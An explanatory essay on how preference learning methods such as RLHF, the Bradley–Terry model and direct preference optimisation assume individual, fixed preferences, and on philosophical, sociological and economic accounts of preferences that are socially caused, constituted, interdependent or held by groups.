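# Preference learning when human preferences are social rather than individual

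## How preference learning works and what it assumes about people

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a model of what people want from their choices, comparisons or ratings. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula. The rules of chess define a win exactly, but nobody has managed to define a helpful answer or a tactful letter that way. Developers instead show people examples, record which ones they prefer, and train the system to produce more like them. This training shapes much of how chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude respond. Preference learning is also the most developed part of value learning, which aims to have AI systems infer what people value from their behaviour and statements.

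Preference learning methods borrow from economics a picture of people as having a private ranking of options that they consult when asked. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have long doubted this picture. Much of what people prefer seems to depend on what others choose, who is watching, the role they occupy and the groups they belong to. How serious a problem this is for preference learning depends on what the methods actually assume, which is easiest to see by looking at how they work.

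### Preferences, utility and choice

A preference is a ranking of one option above another by a person, or by a group acting as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from desires, which concern one thing rather than two, and from claims about which thing is better. "Tea is better than coffee" may be a claim about tea and coffee in general, but a preference for tea is always held by some person or group.

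A utility function is a numerical scale that gives higher numbers to higher-ranked options. If Ann ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 900, 5 and 4, since only the order matters. A ranking can be represented this way only if it is complete (Ann can rank any two options against each other or call them equal) and transitive (if she ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, she ranks tea at least as high as water). Measuring how much more Ann likes tea than coffee requires a scale on which the distances between numbers also have meaning. Economists usually build such a scale from choices between lotteries, while preference learning uses another method, described below.

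In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to what goes on in the mind. If Ann takes tea when she could have had coffee, she has revealed that she ranks tea at least as high. Revealed preferences are rankings that an observer infers from choices, while stated preferences are rankings that people give when asked. Economists have largely not gone as far as Samuelson, and one reason is that choices also depend on beliefs. A student chooses a university course based on what she expects it to lead to, and an observer who doesn't know her expectations will misread her ranking. Asking her what she prefers avoids some of this problem. Asking can also uncover preferences that no choice could reveal, such as a preference for winning one lottery prize over another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an answer may be either a report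 on the speaker's own mind or simply another piece of behaviour.

The data behind most chatbots fall between the two kinds. An annotator, a person who compares or rates AI outputs to produce training data, makes a choice by clicking on one of two answers. But unlike Ann, who has to drink the tea, annotators don't have to live with the answer they click on, so their clicks are closer to stated preferences.

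### From one comparison to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more of it. In RLHF, a model of human judgements produces the reward.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the modern form of preference learning, using video games and simulated robots. Their program showed a contractor two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long. The contractor picked one, called them equal, or said they could not be compared, and the program discarded any pair that could not be compared. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparing easier in some of the tasks. A typical pair took a contractor three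 to five seconds, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify with a hand-written reward.

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the procedure to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Its steps became the template. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to a range of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the system's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and is trained to give higher scores to answers people favoured. In the last step, the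 language model generated answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

This last step penalizes the language model for drifting too far from the model that imitated the contractors. The reward model is reliable only on text roughly like the text people judged, so without the penalty the language model tends to produce odd outputs that score well but read badly. Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

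In that last step, the reward model stands in for the annotators, and no human takes part. The language model is trained to produce responses that reflect whatever influenced the annotators' choices, to the extent that the reward model picked it up. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the system to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly.

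### The Bradley–Terry model

Between the clicks and the scores stands a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.4. The difference is 1, so people should choose A about 73% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^−1) ≈ 0.73. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

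Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. Suppose the reward model gives 0.2 to the answer an annotator chose and 0.5 to the one she rejected. Under the formula, these scores give her choice a probability of only 43%, so training adjusts the model to raise the first score and lower the second. If the chosen answer had already been 3 points ahead, the adjustment would have been slight. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers that no annotator has seen.

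The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves each prediction the same, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to that prompt. The sizes of these differences are estimated from inconsistency in people's choices. If everybody chose A over B every time, the data would show that A ranks higher but would put no upper limit on the gap. If people split 73 to 27 on one pair and 95 to 5 on another, the second gap is three times as wide under the model. Because the scale is built from wavering and disagreement, its meaning depends heavily on why people waver.

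### Related methods

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name as a simpler substitute for RLHF, with no separate reward model. For any reward function, the best language model under the drift penalty multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with the reward. Rearranging this relation expresses the reward in terms of the trained model. Up to a constant, the reward is proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes an answer than the original did. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences in reward, so the constant cancels and developers can train the language model on the comparisons directly. Like RLHF, the method assumes that a hidden reward function generated the annotators' choices.

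Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour instead of comparisons. A person drives a car or tidies a room, and the program looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour sensible. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that comparisons and demonstrations can both be treated as choices, the first between two options shown to the person and the second among all the things the person could have done. The chance of choosing each option grows exponentially with its reward. With only two options, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, apart from a factor for how reliably the person picks the better one. The paper extends the idea to a person switching a robot off, and even to the state of a room. Because someone must have lined up the shoes at the entrance, a robot can infer that somebody wanted them that way, but the family might only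 be following a house rule that none of them much likes.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers now use other training signals alongside human comparisons. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, still calls RLHF the predominant method for aligning large language models, but notes that model judges now provide part of the feedback, which makes it cheaper to collect. In this AI feedback, a language model compares the answers in place of a human annotator, often using written principles or a rubric from the developers. For mathematics and programming, developers can also use automatically checked rewards, which don't depend on anyone's preferences. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against a set of tests.

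People and models now mostly compare responses on qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact, and how to handle a contested question. The Bradley–Terry model is still used for these comparisons. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) describes judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, unlike the simple scoring network of 2022, but training still fits their verdicts to human choices with the same formula. Human preferences also enter through written principles, because the rubric reflects the preferences of whoever writes it.

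### Three assumptions about people

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that RLHF, direct preference optimisation and inverse reinforcement learning all take a reward or utility function to be a good model of human preferences. They object, among other things, that this treats preferences as static and asocial. Applied to the annotator at the screen, the shared picture comes to three assumptions:

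1. Prior ranking: each person has a ranking of the options before anyone asks.
2. Independence: the ranking does not depend on other people, on the audience or on the person's role.
3. Random error: the person's answers report the ranking, with mistakes that follow no pattern.

The oldest assumption is that people already have a ranking before they are asked to compare options. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists it first among the premises behind RLHF, followed by the premise that all preferences can be quantified and measured. In a rival account from psychology, people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question and its setting bring to mind. If so, there may be no preference for the comparison to measure until someone asks.

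The assumption of independence comes more from the reward model's inputs than from any stated doctrine. The model takes in a prompt and an answer, but not who is judging, who will see the verdict or what the other annotators chose, so it cannot represent a ranking that changes with any of these. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert mentions a minority of economists who hold that people have preferences about one another's preferences, and that individual preferences are always embedded in larger social relations. He adds that RLHF does not reflect this view.

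Christiano and colleagues allowed for random error in two ways. The logistic curve lets people sometimes choose the lower-scoring clip, more often when the scores are close. They also assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. More data averages out these random errors but not systematic ones. If something about the setting adds a fixed amount to the appeal of polite answers, even a million comparisons will only give a very precise estimate of quality plus the politeness bonus, with no way to separate the two.

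The data seldom show which kind of error is present. Ouyang and colleagues' training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that every pair of answers differs equally in quality, people who share a single ranking and each pick the better answer 84% of the time would agree at that rate. So would some groups of people who make no mistakes but rank the answers differently, and pooling their answers hides this possibility.

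Engineers have good reason to keep these assumptions. Together, they let a developer pool comparisons from dozens of strangers, without recording anything about the people or the circumstances, and get the single score per answer that reinforcement learning needs. The scores also carry over fairly well to new people. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from some of their annotators and tested them on the rest, the models predicted 69.6% of the new annotators' choices, compared with 72.4% for the annotators in the training data.

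In many cases the assumptions are also harmless, and the formula shows which. A social influence that raises the appeal of both answers equally drops out, because the formula uses only the difference between them. An influence that favours the worse answer does little harm if the gap in quality is large. If the gap is 3 and the social pull towards the worse answer is 1, the share of people who choose the better answer falls from 95% to 88%, and the reward model still learns the right order. With a gap of 0.5, the same pull reduces the share from 62% to 38%, and the reward model learns the wrong order. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. An annotator who knows the president's name will pick the right answer whoever is watching. The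 gap between the poems may be close to zero, in which case a very small pull is enough to determine which scores higher.

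## Five ways in which a preference can be social

A supervisor who walks past an annotator's desk may tip a close comparison, and that is one plain sense in which a preference can be social. Sociologists and philosophers who call preferences social often mean something else, for instance that people learn their tastes from their families, or that they care about one another. These claims have very different consequences for anyone trying to learn preferences from data. At least five of them tend to run together:

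1. Other people caused the preference. A man prefers fish curry to any other dinner because his grandmother cooked it every Friday.
2. The preference is directed at other people. A mother would rather see her daughter recover from an illness than get a promotion herself.
3. The preference is conditional on what other people do. A teenager wants wide trousers while his classmates wear them, and will want narrow ones when the fashion turns.
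4. A social practice makes the content of the preference possible. A couple want to marry instead of simply living together, or a student wants to bow to her teacher as a mark of respect.
5. A group holds the preference. Two tennis partners ask "what should we do?" and rank the plans open to the pair.

The man would still like curry if everyone else gave it up, and his preference is about a dish rather than a person. The mother's concern may come more from biology than from teaching, since other mammals also look after their young. A private ranking can easily include it by treating her daughter's health as one more thing that makes an outcome better. The teenager has an interdependent preference, a ranking that changes with what other people have, choose or prefer, and social scientists have formal models of how such conformity spreads. His case differs from the curry case mainly in timing,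 because his classmates influence him only as long as they keep wearing the trousers, whereas the man still likes curry years after the grandmother's influence ended.

### Causes and constituents

The wish to marry depends on other people in yet another way. A castaway who has never met anyone could, by some unlikely accident of nerves and diet, like exactly the flavour that the grandson likes. She could also want company, or someone to share the fishing with. But to marry is to enter a status that a community recognises and backs with rights and duties, and no state of her nerves could make her want that while she has no idea of such a status.

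A socially caused preference, such as the liking for curry, is one that a person acquired through others but could hold without them. The wish to marry is socially constituted, meaning that it could not exist, or could not have its content, without some social practice, relation or group. A preference can be both. If a woman wants to marry because her parents have nagged her for years, the nagging caused her wish, and the institution of marriage is part of what she wants.

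A person can have the preference without living where the practice exists. A bride shipwrecked on the way to her wedding can still want to marry years later. Her wish can be about marriage only if the practice has existed somewhere, but for the wish to come true, the practice must exist around her.

### Taylor on friendship and Burge on arthritis

The philosopher Charles Taylor developed the idea of social constitution in his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods". He argued against the view that everything good is good for some individual, and that a society's good is therefore the sum of individual shares. Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, traces this view to atomism, the assumption that only individuals are real and that values are properties of individuals.

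National defence and friendship illustrate Taylor's contrast. *Charles Taylor's Langue/Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's "Networks of Giving and Receiving"* (Moore, 2013) explains that people usually provide defence together, but a household could in theory raise an army that protected only itself. Friendship, by definition, requires more than one person. Hoipkemier (2018) describes the same difference as one between what is good "for us" and what is good for me and for you, and adds ballroom dancing and ensemble music as examples of what is good "for us".

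Taylor then turns from the goods to the culture behind them. He distinguishes plain events, such as a sensation, from events that have a meaning only against a background people share, such as a remark or a gesture of respect. He compares this to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's view that individual speech and the shared language depend on each other. A student who bends at the waist shows respect only where people read bowing that way, and elsewhere she may just be stretching. Taylor concludes that if such goods are worth having, the culture that makes them possible is valuable in itself. A dam is merely an instrument, because something else might have stopped the flood, but the gesture could not have had this meaning without that culture.

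Taylor's conclusion about value is open to dispute even if he is right about what the goods consist of. A friendship between Ann and Ben cannot exist without both of them, but it could still be good only because it is good for each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of multiculturalism contrasts Taylor's holism with the liberal theory of Will Kymlicka, who values culture for what it does for individuals and their autonomy. Preference learning needs only the less contested half of Taylor's argument, which concerns what the goods consist of. Ann's preference for friendship with Ben is partly a preference about his attitude to her, whoever the friendship is ultimately good for.

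*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) argues that constitution extends beyond obviously social practices such as marriage and bowing to thoughts about one's own joints. Its thought experiment has three steps. In the first, a patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, most of them true. He thinks he has had it for years and that it is better to have than cancer of the liver. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction.

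In the second step, Burge keeps the patient's entire physical history the same, including his sensations and every word he hears and speaks, and changes only the community. Doctors and dictionaries there apply the word "arthritis" to a wider set of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In the third step, Burge judges that this second patient has no beliefs about arthritis, because nobody around him has a word for that condition and he had no way to pick up the idea. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is right, but he is not talking about arthritis. The two patients therefore have different thoughts even though everything inside them is the same.

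The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this position social externalism and notes that it covers intentions as well as beliefs. The position extends naturally to preferences. Both patients would say they prefer arthritis to liver cancer, but they would be ranking different conditions.

Some philosophers reply that the first patient has a private concept that covers thighs and is mistaken only about which word to use. Burge can respond that the patient gives up his belief when the doctor corrects him, which suggests that he meant the same condition as the doctor. Others say that the community's usage matters only because the patient intends to speak as the experts do, which would make his own intention more fundamental. Michael McKinsey argues that the example does not show that all ascriptions of belief depend on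 the social environment, and that what it does show poses no serious problem for individualism about the mind. The dispute remains open. On either view, the two patients will take the same pills and fill in the questionnaire the same way, but if Burge is right, these identical choices can express different preferences.

### Preferences that belong to a group

The tennis partners raise a question about who holds a preference. The clearest case for saying that a group can hold one comes from a game called Hi-Lo. Ann and Ben sit in separate rooms, and each presses one of two buttons. They get these amounts, in pounds:

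| | Ben presses Hi | Ben presses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Ann presses Hi | 10 each | 0 each |
| Ann presses Lo | 0 each | 1 each |

Almost everyone sees that Hi is the right choice, but this is hard to derive from individual reasoning. Ann expects to do better with Hi if she thinks the chance that Ben presses Hi is above 1 in 11, but Ben's choice depends on what he expects from her. If each expected the other to press Lo, both would be right to press it. Even if Ann knows the payoffs and knows that Ben is rational, she can conclude only that she should press Hi if he will, and the same is true for Ben.

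Even if each person values the other's money as much as their own, the puzzle remains, with payoffs of 20, 2 and 0. A preference directed at others is therefore different from a preference held by a group.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people solve Hi-Lo by team reasoning. Ann asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what Ben will do?" She ranks the four combinations as options for the pair, finds that both pressing Hi is best, and does her part by pressing Hi. She doesn't need to predict Ben's choice first, because she is choosing a plan for both of them.

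Bacharach and Sugden differ on what makes this reasonable. For Bacharach, whose *Beyond Individual Choice* was published posthumously in 2006, thinking as "we" is a frame that a situation may or may not bring to mind, so a team reasoner has to allow for partners who don't think that way. Suppose each player thinks as a team with probability w and otherwise presses Lo. If team reasoners press Hi, each player earns 10w² + (1 − w)² on average, compared with a guaranteed £1 if they press Lo. Hi is the better plan once w exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. Sugden puts more weight on assurance, which requires each member to have reason to believe the others will do their part. He also allows a team to have a ranking that can't be derived by any formula from its members' private rankings. Sugden and Natalie Gold, who edited Bacharach's book together, later developed an account of collective intentions as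 the intentions that team reasoning produces.

A sceptic can explain why Ann and Ben press Hi without assuming that they think as a "we". If Ann guesses that Ben will press a button at random, she presses Hi because it earns her £5 on average, while Lo earns 50p. If Ben expects her to think this way, he presses Hi too. Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden tested this explanation against team reasoning in coordination games, in a paper published in 2010. One of their experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported step-by-step guessing. They concluded that the way people reason depends on the context. People therefore sometimes use team reasoning, but Ann's pressing Hi does not reveal whether she did.

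### Taste as a product of upbringing

The claims so far concern particular preferences, but the strongest sociological thesis covers nearly all preferences. In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that tastes in music, food, furniture and art are products of social position. He drew on a survey of 1,217 people in France in the 1960s. Working-class respondents tended to favour Strauss's *Blue Danube*, for example, while Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* appealed mainly to university teachers and artists.

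Bourdieu explained the pattern by habitus, his term for the lasting dispositions that people form at home and at school and that later guide them without conscious rules. A factory worker's son finds Bach dull and experiences the dullness as a fact about the music, without calculating that Bach is unsuitable for someone of his class. This is mostly a claim about social causation, but it is also partly constitutive, because a taste can count as refined only in contrast to tastes that people regard as common.

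A correlation between class and taste does not prove that class produced the taste, because parents pass on genes as well as an upbringing. Researchers try to separate the two by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing did this in 2005 with Americans' answers to 28 political questions. The average correlation was 0.47 for identical twins and 0.31 for fraternal twins. The standard method doubles the difference to get the share of variation due to genes, which here is 32%. The upbringing that twins share accounted for about 16%, and the remaining half or so came from experiences they did not share and from measurement error.

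These figures fit poorly with the simple view that children learn their tastes from their families. However, they depend on the assumption that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that matter, and critics point out that parents and friends may treat identical twins more alike. Genes can also affect preferences through other people's reactions. For example, a strong child who is praised for playing sport well may come to like sport. In 2001, James Olson and colleagues studied 30 attitudes in 336 pairs of twins and found genetic links between some attitudes and traits such as physical characteristics and academic achievement.

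Heritability also measures only differences between people within one population. Even with a larger sample, the American study could not have measured the effect of elections and political parties, because everyone in it had grown up with them. A preference for one party over another can be partly heritable and still depend entirely on the existence of parties. Twin studies therefore count against the broadest claims about social causation, but they are not evidence against social constitution.

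### Taste as a completed pattern

Bourdieu did not say how a brain would turn exposure into taste. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposed a mechanism, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) developed it further. The theory models each person as having something like a large language model in the brain, already trained on a culture's language and customs. In this theory, people act by predictive pattern completion, which means continuing a sequence in the most likely way, as a language model continues a text.

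Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table. This observation enters a temporary store called the global workspace, along with relevant memories such as "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples". The network then receives the question "What does Alice do next?", and its continuation, "Alice eats the apple", becomes her action. The episode goes into her memory. With enough repetition, a pattern passes from memory into the network's weights, and Alice then follows it without recalling anything.

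Small changes to the workspace change the choice. If Alice remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that her community forbids apples would affect her choice more strongly and in many more situations. If the table holds an apple and a plate, she needs no memory that plates are inedible, because the network has already learned this. The workspace can also hold answers to questions that people implicitly ask themselves. The sequence that matters most to Leibo and colleagues is "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?" and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

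In this model, a preference results from the process rather than starting it. The 2024 paper describes someone who has many happy memories of listening to sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music and few of listening to electronic dance music. When asked what kind of person they are, they infer from these memories that they prefer folk music. They then choose it again, which adds another memory. Leibo and colleagues quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie's suggestion that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, more than the other way round.

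Their best example of skilled action comes from a study of Hadza bow makers in Tanzania. The bow makers produce effective hunting bows, but many didn't know some of the design trade-offs, and most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". This looks more like completing a pattern learned from elders than calculating which design works best. But bow making is a craft with a long tradition, and cultural learning may play a smaller part when someone chooses between two bananas.

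In 1961, the sociologist Dennis Wrong criticized a similar picture of people as "oversocialized". The dominant theory in American sociology at the time explained social order by the norms that people absorb. If people fully absorb their society's norms and want approval above all, it is hard to explain why anyone breaks a norm or resents following one. Drawing on Freud, Wrong argued that people have bodies and drives that socialization never fully controls, and that someone can absorb a norm, break it and feel guilty.

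Leibo and colleagues cite Wrong and deny that they treat humans as "culturally programmed dopes". People in their model have several identities, which may conflict, and their own memories. The model also allows for influences that are not social, such as the pain of touching a fire. But Leibo and colleagues assume for most purposes that adults who share a culture have nearly the same network, so differences between these adults have to come from their memories. Twin studies suggest that inherited differences matter too. In the model, hunger enters Alice's mind as a sentence, and the network continues it with eating because people in its training data ate when they were hungry. But Wrong argued that hunger drives people whether or not their culture has a script for it.

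Mark Granovetter, another American sociologist, took a middle position in 1985. He argued that the purely self-interested individual and the oversocialized one are both wrongly assumed to decide alone, the second by following social rules he has already absorbed. Granovetter thought people pursue their own purposes, but within continuing relationships that affect what they do. For example, diamond merchants can close large deals on a handshake because they belong to a close community where news of cheating spreads quickly. This objection is less of a problem for pattern completion than Wrong's is, because Bob's request changes Alice's choice without any general rule about apples. It matters to her because he is her friend and asked a few minutes ago.

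### Is pattern completion simpler than maximising utility?

Leibo and colleagues claim that their account fits human behaviour as well as utility theories do, with fewer assumptions. To show the equal fit, they imagine a workspace that contains the statement that the goal of a game is to maximise some quantity. A powerful enough network will complete the pattern with the moves that maximise it, so the network can do anything a maximiser can. Utility theory assumes both a maximising mechanism and a utility function that the theorist supplies from outside, and pattern completion needs neither. Pattern completion also offers an explanation of where tastes come from. Economists have often left that question aside, and Gary Becker and George Stigler thought they could largely do without an answer by treating tastes as stable.

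The argument for equal fit is too easy, because the same network, given suitable memories, could also imitate someone who minimises the quantity or ignores it. If an account can fit any behaviour, the fact that it fits people's actual behaviour is only weak evidence for it. The account needs to specify in advance which memories Alice will retrieve and what her network has learned, and Leibo and colleagues leave the details of that learning to future research.

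Whether pattern completion needs fewer assumptions also depends on what it is compared with. A language model has a vast number of weights fitted to human writing, much of which describes what people like, while an economist can summarise Alice's choice between two fruits with a single number. Leibo and colleagues answer that reward-based theories also need a store of common sense, so the reward function is an extra part. This argument works against models of the mind that contain both a trained network and a reward signal, but not against an economist who wants only a compact summary of choices, not a theory of thought. The 2024 paper also concedes that pattern completion suggests no immediate role for dopamine, a brain chemical whose role reward-based theories explain well.

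In any fixed situation, the two descriptions can be translated into each other. Suppose the network gives the apple a probability of 0.8 and the banana 0.2. If each action's score is the logarithm of its probability, the scores differ by 1.39, and the Bradley–Terry formula recovers the apple's probability of 0.8 from that difference. The theories differ when the situation changes. If Bob's request lowers the apple's probability to 0.1, the score difference falls from 1.39 to −2.20. The network produces this change when one sentence is added to its input, while a utility theorist has to treat "the apple Bob asked for" as a new option with its own score.

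In a holiday example from the 2024 paper, a person's health-conscious side prefers the beach to the mountains, their adventurous side prefers the mountains to a city tour, and their intellectual side prefers the city tour to the beach. A different side decides each comparison, so the preferences form a cycle, which no utility function over the three holidays can represent. If the person followed each preference 73% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would give all three holidays the same score. The case for pattern completion is therefore strongest where preferences change with context or experience, while a utility function remains the simpler description of stable choices among familiar options.

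### Learning each kind from data

If the man reliably chooses curry, a high score for curry is correct, and a learner can assign it without any information about the grandmother. The cause of the taste matters when the learner has to predict how the taste will change. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a person whose taste moves from rock to electronic music, which violates standard inverse reinforcement learning's assumption of a fixed reward. The cause also matters when the goal is to determine how far a choice is the person's own. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that putting career before relationships looks the same in a preference ordering whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure.

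When someone's preference is about other people, the learner has to record what happens to those people. If a mother gives her daughter the last seat on a bus, a program that tracks only the mother's comfort will infer that she likes standing. Adding up preferences across people creates another problem, because it counts the daughter's comfort twice, once in her own ranking and once in her mother's.

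Pooling data can hide conditional preferences. Suppose 90% of teenagers choose whichever trousers are in fashion, and half the comparisons come from a year of wide trousers and half from a year of narrow ones. The pooled choices split evenly, so a Bradley–Terry model gives both widths the same score, as if teenagers had no preference between them. Recording what everyone else wore would help, but it would not fully separate conformity from private taste. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) notes that people tend to surround themselves with others who have similar preferences, so friends may match without copying one another. Experiments can better separate the two by changing the conditions. In that study, conformist learning dominated when participants expected punishment and became less frequent when they expected reward, and individuals differed widely in how they learned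 from others.

For preferences that depend on a practice, the main problem is how to describe the options. A robot that records only joint angles will register that the student bent forward by 30 degrees, and may infer that she likes bending. To learn that she wanted to show respect, it needs the concept of a bow and the information that people around her share that concept. Language models start with an advantage because they are trained on text full of such concepts. Burge's argument suggests that a risk remains, since annotators from two communities may both prefer the "respectful" answer but mean different things by the word. Their clicks alone will not reveal the difference.

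A learner that questions a group's members one at a time may miss a preference the group holds. Ann can reasonably answer that what she wants to press depends on Ben, but when asked what the two of them should do, she says they should press Hi. Groups also tend to state only their first choice. Leibo and colleagues observe that people say "this is how we do it around here" and rarely add what they would accept instead. In their example, two communities rank three actions in one order and two rank them in reverse, so all four put the same moderate action second. A learner that hears only the first choices will learn the two extremes and never find out that the compromise exists. Comparing every pair of actions would show all three tied.

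## Preferences that depend on what other people choose

A teenager who wants wide trousers only while his classmates wear them is following the fashion. If every pupil in the school is like him, their preferences are harder to describe, because each pupil's choice is part of the fashion that the others follow. The school can settle on trousers that most of its pupils would not have picked alone. A program that learns from their choices will then mistake the influence of the crowd for the appeal of the trousers.

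In *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, Manski (2000) distinguishes three ways in which one person's action can affect another's choice. A couple may skip a restaurant because its tables are full, which changes their options. They may pick it because a long queue suggests good food, which changes their beliefs. Or they may want to eat where everyone else eats. Only in this last case is their preference interdependent, because their ranking of restaurants itself depends on other people. Manski's plainest example of such a preference is driving, where all drivers want to be on the side of the road that others use, though few care which side that is.

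A record of who ate where looks the same in all three cases, but the couple's next choice may differ. A bad review will put them off if they took the queue as evidence about the food, but it will matter much less if they wanted to join the crowd.

### Conformity, distinction and relative position

Conformity makes an option more attractive as more people choose it, and a taste for distinction makes it less attractive. The economist Harvey Leibenstein named these the bandwagon and snob effects in 1950. Some parents like a baby name more because it is popular, while others reject it once it becomes common. People sometimes conform or differ to be seen doing so, but they may have other reasons. A woman may join the messaging app her friends use just to reach them.

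People can care about their relative position, meaning how much they have compared with others. Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people accumulate wealth largely to rank above their neighbours, so no general rise in wealth can satisfy them. Fred Hirsch later introduced the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on how one's share compares with other people's. Competing for such goods is like standing on tiptoe in a crowd, which gives one person a better view but helps nobody if everyone does it.

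In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, faculty and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. About half chose the lower income. They cared much less about how their holiday time compared with other people's, and most wanted more of it even if others got more still.

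David Card and colleagues found a similar concern among people with real salaries rather than imaginary ones. They told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' pay. Employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and their jobs, while those above the median became no more satisfied. An annotator choosing between $50,000 and $100,000, with no mention of anyone else's income, will pick $100,000, and the learner's data won't show that she also cares how her income compares with other people's.

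In 1949, James Duesenberry used relative position to explain a puzzle about saving. In any one year, richer American families saved a larger fraction of their income than poorer ones, but the fraction that the country saved had not risen over the decades as it grew richer. Duesenberry proposed that families' spending is influenced by what their neighbours spend. A family whose income overtakes its neighbours' can easily match their spending, so it saves more. When all incomes rise together, relative positions don't change, so families don't save a larger fraction.

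### A model of conformity

Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, gave conformity what is now its standard mathematical form. Everyone in a community chooses between two options, A (coded +1) and B (coded −1). Apart from chance, the choice depends on three quantities:

- h is the private taste, which is positive if people lean towards A when they ignore each other.
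- J is the social weight, which is positive for conformity and negative for distinction.
- m is the average choice that people expect from the others, from −1 (everyone chooses B) to +1 (everyone chooses A). An average of 0.5 means that 75% choose A, because the share is (1 + m)/2.

Choosing A is worth h + Jm to a member of the community, and choosing B is worth −(h + Jm), plus a random personal amount for each. If the difference between the random amounts follows a logistic distribution with scale 1, people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a difference in scores of 2(h + Jm). This difference is also the log-odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of A to the chance of B. A reward model fitted to the community's choices therefore learns private taste (h) and social pull (Jm) as a single number.

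The model also requires people's expectations to be correct. If everyone expects the average m, the choices they make must produce that average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average choice is tanh(h + Jm), where tanh is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. An equilibrium is therefore any value of m for which

m = tanh(h + Jm)

When J is 1 or less, only one value of m fits. If people start to expect the average to be 0.1 higher, the actual average rises by less than 0.1, so any disturbance dies away. When J is above 1, a rise in expectations can produce an even larger rise in actual choices, and the community can settle at either of two very different averages. A third solution lies between them, but it is unstable, so the smallest push moves the community towards one of the other two.

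A strong private taste removes the second stable outcome. With J = 1.5, two stable outcomes exist only if h lies between about −0.21 and 0.21, meaning that between 40% and 60% of people would choose A if they ignored each other. Conformity of this strength can therefore reverse the majority only on a close question. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (Gallo, 2009) notes that physicists use the same mathematics for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

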